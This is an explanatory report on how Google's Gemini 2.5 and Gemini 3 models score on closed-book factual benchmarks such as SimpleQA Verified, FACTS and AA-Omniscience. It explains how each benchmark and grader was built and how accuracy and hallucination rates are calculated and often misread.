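# Accuracy and wrong answers in Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 on closed-book factual questions

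## Closed-book tests, their scores and the Gemini models tested

In November 2025, Google's large language model Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, a new test of short factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) reports that the model had a hallucination rate of 88% on the same test, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to nearly nine in ten of the questions it did not answer correctly.

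Gemini is Google's family of large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from huge collections of writing. In the process they also learn facts, which are stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, while the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions it did not answer correctly. Because the two scores have different denominators, the same model can rank first on accuracy and do badly on hallucination rate.

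### Answering from memory

A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from memory, without search, documents or other tools. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020). Most earlier work on question answering either gave the system an article containing the answer or let it look the answer up in an outside source. The three researchers gave their model only the question, so any right answer had to come from its parameters (weights).

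Search would obscure that measurement. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a series of small language models called nanochat, first with the question alone and then with a passage from their own training text that contained the answer. Every model improved a great deal with the passage, and the smaller models gained relatively more. A model that has stored little can therefore perform fairly close to one that has stored a lot when both have the text. *SimpleQA Verified*, by Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025), uses the term parametric factuality for the recall of facts from the weights, as distinct from the ability to work from a supplied document or use a search tool.

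Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that even a chatbot that can search the web needs knowledge to search well. A user who asks about "MCP" usually means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, but a model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. This is a good reason to measure memory, but a closed-book score is not a guide to how often the same model errs with search switched on. The nanochat results suggest that the two can differ a lot.

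### SimpleQA and its three grades

The current format goes back to SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released on 30 October 2024. The best-known earlier closed-book sets, TriviaQA (2017) and Natural Questions (2019), had become too easy for new models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes how the company hired people to browse the web and write short questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

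Under the rules in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a writer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The writer had to ask which city or which company. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers matched. As a last check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer 94.4% of the time. About half of the mismatches came from problems with the questions, such as reputable sources that disagree, so OpenAI estimates that around 3% of the set is faulty.

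The question writers also had to make the test hard, so they could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. This helps distinguish good models from better ones, but it also means that a model's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA doesn't show how often it errs in ordinary use, where many questions are easier.

Models reply in free text, and a second language model grades each reply. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a single letter for one of three grades. In OpenAI's example, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst.

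- A correct reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Wout Weghorst" will do, and so will a longer sentence that adds the minutes in which he scored.
- A wrong reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge attached. A reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too is wrong.
- A "not attempted" reply neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. The usual case is a model that declines, by saying that it does not know or by telling the user to look it up.

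Under the SimpleQA instructions, expressing doubt about an answer does not change whether it is graded correct or wrong, so a model that flagged every guess as a guess would score the same as one that flagged none. For example, if a model is asked for the names of Barack Obama's children and replies that it doesn't know them but that he has three, the answer is graded wrong, because he has two. A response that does not commit to an answer counts as declining. This includes naming Malia but being unsure of the other child, or answering "around 100k" when the true figure is 120k.

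Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded replies by hand, 100 of each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. Haas and colleagues later looked for problems with the grader and found that it is inconsistent on soft refusals and hedged replies, which makes counts of how often a model declines to answer less reliable.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) keep this scheme in *AA-Omniscience* but add a fourth grade, "partially correct", for replies that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview as the grader because its grades agreed best with those of human graders. The two tests also treat hedging somewhat differently. A reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers two candidate names counts as declined on AA-Omniscience, while SimpleQA's grader is instructed to mark similar lists of guesses as wrong,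 so the rates of declining on the two tests are not quite comparable.

### The scores

All the scores are calculated from counts of these grades. Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers, a the number of questions the model declined and N the total number of questions. AA-Omniscience also uses p, the number of partially correct answers, which is zero on SimpleQA. The last column of the table shows each score for an invented model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 10.

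| Score | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Attempt rate | (c + p + i) / N | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + i), with p = 0 | 50 / 90 = 55.6% |
| F1-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + a), with p = 0 | 100 / 190 = 52.6% |
| Wrong-answer share | i / N | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + p + a) | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (c − i) / N | 100 × 10 / 100 = 10 |

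The F1-score is the main score for SimpleQA and for SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version of it. It is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two. This mean equals 2 divided by the sum of N/c and (c + i)/c, which simplifies to the formula in the table because N = c + i + a. A wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as a declined one, so it lowers the score more.

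Two models can have about the same F1-score even when one gives far more wrong answers. Wei and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F1-score of 30%, and that a model that gets 80% of its attempted questions right reaches about the same score with an overall accuracy of only 19%. On 100 questions, the first model gives 70 wrong answers and the second gives about five.

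The Omniscience Index adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and does not change for a declined or partial answer. It runs from −100 to 100 and is above zero only when the model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The SimpleQA paper had already described a fixed penalty for wrong answers but left its size open; Jackson and colleagues set it equal to the reward for a correct answer. They acknowledge the odd result that a model that declined every question would score 0, higher than any model with more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, renames the Index "Net Score" and keeps the same scale.

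### Reading the hallucination rate

The invented model has a hallucination rate of 80%, but only 44% of its answers are false, because it answered 90 questions and got 40 of them wrong. The hallucination rate covers only the 50 questions it failed to get right, of which it answered 40 wrongly and declined 10. A far more knowledgeable model with 90 right, 8 wrong and 2 declined would also have a hallucination rate of 80%, since 8 of its 10 misses were wrong answers, but only 8 of its 98 answers would be false.

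Converting the rate into a number of wrong answers requires the accuracy as well:

wrong-answer share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

For the two models above this gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%.

Accuracy can also rise while the hallucination rate stays the same. Suppose the first model correctly answers ten more questions, eight that it had answered wrongly and two that it had declined. It now has 60 right, 32 wrong and 8 declined. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and there are fewer wrong answers, but the hallucination rate is still 80% (32 out of 40). Suppose instead that it gains no correct answers but declines 35 of the 40 questions it used to get wrong. Accuracy stays at 50%, the hallucination rate falls to 10%, and the Index rises from 10 to 45. Because the two measures can change separately, Artificial Analysis now counts them separately in its overall ranking of models.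 Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

Some news coverage of Gemini 3 Pro misread the hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* reported the model's 88% hallucination rate as its accuracy. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defined the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. That cannot be right, because the accuracy and hallucination rate it gave for Gemini 3 Pro add up to more than 100%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, about a sister model, correctly explained that the rate is not the share of all answers that are false.

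TechRadar described the rate as covering cases where the correct reply would have been "I don't know", and Artificial Analysis similarly describes it as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. That reading is reasonable but goes a little further than the formula. The denominator contains every question the model did not answer correctly, whether it never stored the fact or may have stored it and confused it with another. Lucky guesses count as correct, so they are excluded. A rate of 88% means that when Gemini 3 Pro did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate alone cannot establish whether the model had any internal sign that its answers were shaky, or whether it could have identified those questions beforehand.

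### The Gemini models by date

Google sold Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 in sizes, with Pro as the larger model and Flash as the faster and cheaper one. Google often releases a model first as a "preview", and test results may refer to that early version. For example, Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with access from Google before the public release.

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash became generally available in June 2025, according to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.
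- Gemini 3 Pro came out in preview on 18 November 2025, two days after Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience.
- Gemini 3 Flash followed in December 2025.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, again in preview, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported.
- Gemini 4 Argon dates from 30 September 2026, when Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it. Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October.
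- Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented as Google's strongest model, followed on 28 October 2026. General access came on 10 November, with Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).
- Gemini 4 Neon, a lower-cost model, arrived on 18 November 2026 with Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

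## Accuracy gains on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS

Haas and colleagues published SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, about three months after the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first on the new test with 55% of the questions right. Gemini 3 Pro reached 72% two months later. It also leads FACTS, a wider set of factuality tests. Google researchers built both benchmarks, so how much an outsider can learn from the gains depends partly on how they chose and graded the questions.

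### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues revised OpenAI's SimpleQA because they thought its flaws made progress hard to measure. Some of the reference answers were wrong, and some question writers had written the same kind of question repeatedly. For example, 119 questions, nearly 3% of the set, are about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The researchers removed questions in stages and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score on those that remained.

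| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Near-duplicates removed, by meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Near-duplicates removed, by shared words | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Publishers' restrictions applied | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Answer types and topics balanced | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Non-numeric answers checked | 1,117 | 56.1 |
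| Numeric answers checked | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Acceptable ranges added to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Easiest questions dropped | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Every SimpleQA question comes with at least two web pages that support its answer. When several questions cited the same page, the researchers kept only one of the questions. They chose it at random from the ones that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, or from the whole group if there were none. They also used these three models to measure difficulty in later stages.

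Near-duplicate questions can cite different pages, so the researchers looked for them separately. They first converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated two questions as too similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.77 (the maximum is 1). Then they compared the questions' wording, giving more weight to rare words, and checked the closest matches by hand. This second step found, among others, a group of seven questions about *South Park* episodes.

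The researchers next removed 809 questions, regardless of quality, because their sources came from publishers that had used a robots.txt file to tell Google, OpenAI or Anthropic not to train on their pages. Niche facts may appear on only a handful of sites, so a model whose developer respected these controls might never have seen the answer.

Dates made up 32.8% of the original answers and people's names 24.1%, and too many questions were about science and technology. The researchers cut questions from these categories, again keeping the harder ones. Dates make up 22% of the finished set and people 20%, according to the SimpleQA Verified page of Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself.

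To check the answers, Haas and colleagues compared the original reference pages with what several search-equipped models found. They removed ambiguous questions and corrected answers where they could. They also removed questions with numeric answers unless every source was within 5% of SimpleQA's figure.

The checking made the test easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 over those three stages, with 1.9 points coming from accepting a range of numbers as answers to the same questions. Some of the errors that SimpleQA had counted against the model were therefore probably faults in the test. The researchers then removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. This is close to the original 55.1 partly because of how many easy questions they chose to remove.

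### Changes to the grader

The researchers also revised the grading model's instructions. To find where it graded inconsistently, they had it grade each reply ten times at a high randomness setting, then read the replies whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers were one cause of inconsistency. For example, one reply gave a calculated figure of 180 for the number of stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and the grader marked the reply right in some runs and wrong in others.

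OpenAI's instructions required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. Under that rule, the grader failed a reply that gave Edinburgh Castle 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference figure was 2,111,578. SimpleQA Verified lists an acceptable range with each numeric answer, about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. Small counts and inherently exact quantities must still match exactly. The researchers sorted roughly 200 numeric answers this way, and 44% of them needed an exact match.

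Under the new rule for hedged replies, a reply can mention several candidate answers, and the grader judges the one the model finally commits to. If the model commits to none, the grader records the question as declined. This will tend to move a few replies from "wrong" to "declined". The new instructions also limit the grader to the part of a reply that answers the question, and they include more examples of how models decline.

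*KoSimpleQA* (2025), which describes a Korean test of the same kind, found that the grader still recorded some irrelevant answers and some garbled text as declined when they should have counted as wrong. Such errors make a model look more cautious than it is. They can hardly matter for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the grader recorded only 1.1% of the model's replies as declined.

### The September 2025 results

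Haas and colleagues ran 13 models without tools and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table shows six of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | F1-score | Accuracy | Attempt rate | Accuracy on attempted questions | Wrong-answer share (derived) | Hallucination rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% | 43.6% | 98% |
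| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 43.7% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% | 16.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2 | 27.8% | 96.9% | 28.7% | 69.1% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.6 | 17.3% | 40.4% | 42.8% | 23.1% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.1 | 10.2% | 84.0% | 12.1% | 73.8% | 82% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 553 right and 436 wrong, and declined 11. GPT-5 got 509 right and 437 wrong, and declined 54. The two models gave almost the same number of wrong answers, and Gemini's lead consists of questions that GPT-5 declined. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about three points in either direction, so the 4.4-point lead is fairly small.

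The three Gemini models differed much more in how many questions they got right than in how often they answered. Flash got half as many questions right as Pro, but its attempt rate was only two percentage points lower. Flash answered incorrectly on nearly all the questions that Pro got right and it didn't, and its wrong-answer share was 69%. Flash Lite, the smallest and cheapest of the three, declined more often, at 16%, but still gave about seven wrong answers for every right one.

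Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, by contrast, declined almost two-thirds of the questions. It ranks well below Gemini 2.5 Flash on accuracy and is practically tied with it on F1-score, but Flash gave 691 wrong answers and Opus 4 gave 163. Neither metric shows that difference, though a user who relies on the model's answers would notice it.

Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it answered, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Opus 4 answered only a third of the questions, presumably the ones it was surer of, while Gemini answered nearly all of them. Accuracy over all questions understates what Opus 4 had stored, since guessing would surely have got it some right answers on the 645 questions it declined. But to match Gemini, it would have had to get 56% of those right, a higher rate than on the questions it chose to answer. So Gemini 2.5 Pro very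 probably had more facts available, though it also gave far more wrong answers.

### The rise to 72.1%

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that it scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gain of 17.6 points is far larger than chance would explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 55.3% in September, but the 0.8-point difference between its two scores is well within chance. The share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly fell from 45.5% to 27.9%, a cut of nearly two-fifths. When Haas and colleagues switched tools on, scores on the same test were nearly perfect.

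The comparison also listed GPT-5.1 at 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 29.3%, which makes Gemini's lead look larger than it was. OpenAI's older o3 had scored 51.6% in September, so Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points ahead of OpenAI's best earlier result, compared with 37 points ahead of GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions when Epoch AI asked them without any added instructions, so its accuracy in that test could not exceed 36%, regardless of how many answers it had stored.

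Google's comparison gives only accuracy for this test, not how Gemini 3 Pro's remaining 27.9% divided between wrong answers and declined questions. The closest figure is from Epoch AI, which found that the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, declined 2% of the same questions. If Gemini 3 Pro declined about as often, roughly 26% of its replies were wrong and its hallucination rate was about 93%.

Google's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, presented the 72.1% as "great progress on factual accuracy" and described the model as highly reliable. The score does show progress, but it is weaker evidence of reliability, which also depends on how a model responds to questions it can't answer.

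### FACTS Parametric

Google published much fuller figures for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, with the FACTS suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests. Parametric covers closed-book questions, and Search covers questions that a model answers with a web search tool. Grounding tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document, and Multimodal covers questions about images. The FACTS Score is the average accuracy on the four tests.

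The Parametric test has 2,104 questions, half of them public and half private. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected the interests of many users and chose those on the least common topics. The final questions include who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan) and what the boiling point of triphosgene is. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, gave a provisional answer to each question, and the researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer. They then tested five open-weight models on the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered correctly from memory. Finally, three people checked each remaining question and answer on the web and confirmed the Wikipedia page. They could fix faulty items, and the researchers dropped any that nobody could fix.

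The Wikipedia rule makes errors easier to interpret. Nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, so when a model misses one of these questions, the fact was probably in its training data and the model either didn't retain it or failed to recall it. SimpleQA uses more obscure sources, so its questions are more likely to involve facts that were missing from the training data.

Grading follows SimpleQA's scheme, with an extra label for cases where the grader cannot decide whether a reply matches the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every reply three times, and the score is the average. The main score is plain accuracy, but Cheng and colleagues also report how often each model declined to answer, which they call the hedging rate. The derived columns here are approximate because they count undecided grades as wrong.

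| Model | Accuracy | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions | Wrong-answer share (derived) | Hallucination rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% | 22% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% | 35% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 31% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 32.3% | 64% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9% | 31.3% | 42.2% | 40% | 56% |

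Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This rate counts every question the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Both models hardly ever declined, so the share of wrong answers fell by about as much, from 35% of all questions to 22%.

Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer about 500 of the 2,104 questions correctly, compared with about 775 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the hallucination rate, which is the share of these failures that were wrong answers rather than declined questions, barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro declined only about 30 of the questions it failed on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 40. A user would still be better off with Gemini 3 Pro, because 78% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

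When they answered, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about equally often (64.3% and 64.5%). Gemini answered more questions, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and a ranking by accuracy treats the two as equal. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under plain accuracy.

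### FACTS Search and the suite as a whole

The Search test has 1,884 questions, most of which require several facts in sequence. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. All models use the same search engine, Brave. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory.

On FACTS Search, where models can use a search tool, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.9%, which Google DeepMind reports as a 55% cut in errors. Wrong answers alone, leaving out declined questions, fell by half, from about 24% of questions to 12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 12.6% of the Search questions but only 1.9% of the Parametric ones, which it had to answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 21.5% and 5.1%. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the models were able to decline and very seldom did so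 when relying on memory alone.

Gemini 3 Pro's overall FACTS Score was 68.8%, up from 62.1%. The entire rise came from Parametric and Search, which test whether a model can produce facts from memory and by searching. Both models scored about 46% on Multimodal. The newer model did worse on Grounding, which tests whether a model stays within a given document, scoring 69.0% against 74.2%.

### Google's role in the tests

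A company that builds a benchmark can unintentionally favor its own models through its choice of questions, the answer key or the grader. There are good reasons to think SimpleQA Verified doesn't have this bias, and somewhat weaker reasons to think FACTS doesn't.

OpenAI wrote the SimpleQA questions, and one of its models graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1-score of 55.1 on the full set, half a point below its score on Google's filtered version, SimpleQA Verified. The filtering narrowed its lead over its closest rival, GPT-5, from 4.6 points to 3.3, because GPT-5 gained 1.8 points. Removing restricted publishers added only 0.6 points to Gemini's score, although it might have favoured Google if it had left mainly pages that Google trains on. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o each scored about four points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original. Some loss was likely, since GPT-4o was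 one of the three models used to select hard questions and Opus 4 is closely related to another. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, even though the third model was its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answer key and graded the replies. The benchmark excluded questions for which it found no answer supported by Wikipedia, which could favour facts that Gemini models handle well. Cheng and colleagues checked the grading against a mixed panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. They did not run a similar check on the choice of questions. Any such bias should have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro at least as much as Gemini 3 Pro, so it is a poor explanation for the 13-point gap between them. It could explain part of the gap between Gemini and other companies' models.

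Leaked answers could also raise scores. SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, so a model may have seen them in training and could repeat the answers without having learned the facts elsewhere. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct, but mentions no such suspicion about Gemini on its page. For FACTS, the Kaggle platform keeps half of the questions private and runs the tests. This protects against leaks, but it is not an outside check because Google owns Kaggle.

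Results from other organisations also support the accuracy gains. The Chinese company DeepSeek lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6% on SimpleQA Verified, V4 Pro at 57.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 46.2% in a table promoting V4 Pro, its own model. Companies often copy a rival's published score into such tables, so this is weaker evidence than a new run of the test would be. The best evidence is still Gemini 3 Pro's first place in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis used its own questions for that test.

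## Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience in late 2025

The questions on AA-Omniscience cover professional subjects such as law and medicine, and the prompt tells every model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy by a wide margin and gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both models had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that they gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions they did not answer correctly.

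### Questions written by GPT-5

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose domains that together account for 44% of US wages and in which people already use language models heavily.

An automated agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, revised and filtered the questions. It took facts from authoritative publications, such as official software documentation, and turned them into questions that each had one short, exact answer. Because the answers came from these publications, GPT-5 could write questions that it could not have answered without them.

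The agent rewrote questions that were ambiguous or that made sense only with the source at hand. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Another draft question, about which error appears "in the example of super.prop", was unanswerable without knowing which example it meant, so the agent instead asked which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. The agent discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that is a fact about a web page, not about Python.

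Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tested each one on models from many leading laboratories to check that the set was hard enough. They preferred recent sources, but fewer than 2% of the questions depend on facts first published in 2025, so a model with slightly older training data is at little disadvantage.

Artificial Analysis published 600 of the AA-Omniscience questions, or 10%, and kept the rest private so that developers could not train on them. The public questions have the same mix of topics as the full set, and each model scores about the same on both. There are too few public questions to compare models on a single topic.

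### The prompt and the four grades

The prompt gives the topic and instructs the model to reply with only the answer. It also instructs the model to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

This instruction makes the high hallucination rates harder to excuse, since it explicitly allowed the models to decline. It is fairly mild, however. Jackson and colleagues describe it as telling models to answer only when confident, but the prompt doesn't mention confidence. A model with a plausible but uncertain answer could reasonably give it or decline. The prompt also doesn't say that a wrong answer loses a point.

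The September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers. One sample question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off when it burns. The model must answer in millions of Btu to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

| Reply | Grade | Effect on the Index | Counts as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | +1 | No |
| "25" | Partially correct | 0 | No |
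| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect | −1 | Yes |
| A statement that the model isn't certain without checking a source | Not attempted | 0 | No |

The grader can mark an incomplete answer incorrect rather than partially correct. Under its instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of the NumPy software library. The instructions are also inconsistent about extra detail. An answer of 28.1 million is partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, but 100.2 million is fully correct when the reference answer is 100 million.

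Jackson and colleagues run each model through the questions once. They also tested a sample of models ten times and found that the standard deviation of the Index was below 0.005. This must refer to the Index before they multiply it by 100, because one more correct answer raises the published figure by about 0.017. On the published scale, the standard deviation is under half a point, so repeating the test would rarely change a score by more than a point.

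### Results from November and December 2025

Of the 36 models in the original paper, only three had an Index above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both had higher accuracy. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro third in accuracy, behind Grok 4 and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Neither Gemini model led in any of the six domains.

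The table shows the main results as Artificial Analysis first reported them. The wrong-answer shares and GPT-5's Index are calculated from the other figures.

| Date in 2025 | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 November | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| 16–17 November | Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| 16–17 November | GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
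| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 53–54% | 88% | about 40% | 13 |
| 25 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions because it declined less often.

Gemini 3 Pro then beat Grok 4 by about 14 points on accuracy, but led Claude 4.1 Opus by only 8 points on the Index. Artificial Analysis attributed the smaller lead to Gemini's higher hallucination rate. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude Opus 4.5 second on both accuracy and the Index.

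Gemini 3 Flash took first place on both measures in December. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) reports a 91% hallucination rate for the model, three points higher than for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and attributes the higher Index to better accuracy, not fewer hallucinations.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro compared

The published figures for Gemini 3 Pro are consistent with one another. If the model answered 54 of every 100 questions correctly, it did not answer 46 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those 46, or about 40, and gave partial answers or declined to answer the other 6. The Index is the 54 right answers minus the 40 or so wrong ones, which comes to between 13 and 14. An accuracy of 53.7% would give about 13, which probably explains why The Decoder reported 53% and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported 54%.

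The launch announcement doesn't give Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, but the model came third, so it got at most 39% of the questions right. With a hallucination rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, it must have answered at least 54% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro.

By March 2026, the results page that Jackson and colleagues keep up to date listed more exact accuracy figures of 39.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy had also risen for Grok 4 (from 39% to 41.4%), GPT-5 (from 39% to 40.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (from 43% to 45.7%). These changes are too large to come from running the test again, and they affect models from four companies, so the most likely cause is a change to the answer key or the grading. A fair comparison should use figures from the same date, so the counts below are calculated from the March 2026 percentages.

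| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 2,340 | 3,354 | +1,014 |
| Wrong answers | 3,198 | 2,406 | −792 |
| Partial or declined | 462 | 240 | −222 |
| Accuracy | 39.0% | 55.9% | +16.9 points |
| Wrong-answer share | 53.3% | 40.1% | −13.2 points |
| Hallucination rate | 87.4% | 90.9% | +3.5 points |
| Index | −14.3 | 15.8 | +30.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro gave a quarter fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its partial answers and declined questions fell more, by almost half, so its hallucination rate rose slightly. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, it would have partially answered or declined about 334 of the 2,646 questions it didn't get right, instead of 240. It may therefore have become a little more likely to answer. But the published figures don't separate partial answers from declined questions, so part of the drop could come from more precise answers, such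 as "24.8" where the older model replied "25".

The two Flash models changed in the same way. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash answered 54.0% of questions correctly, nearly twice the 28.9% of the September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its share of wrong answers was lower (42% against 64%), but its hallucination rate was higher (92% against 89%). Gemini 3 Flash had also fallen behind Gemini 3 Pro on both accuracy and the Index, so its first place in December was narrow.

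Some versions of Gemini 2.5 answered less readily. The original Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 71% with reasoning (working through the question in text before replying) and 93% without it. The September version, with reasoning, got 229 more questions right than the original but gave 641 more wrong answers, so its Index fell from about −28 to −35. The often-quoted 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash matches the September version.

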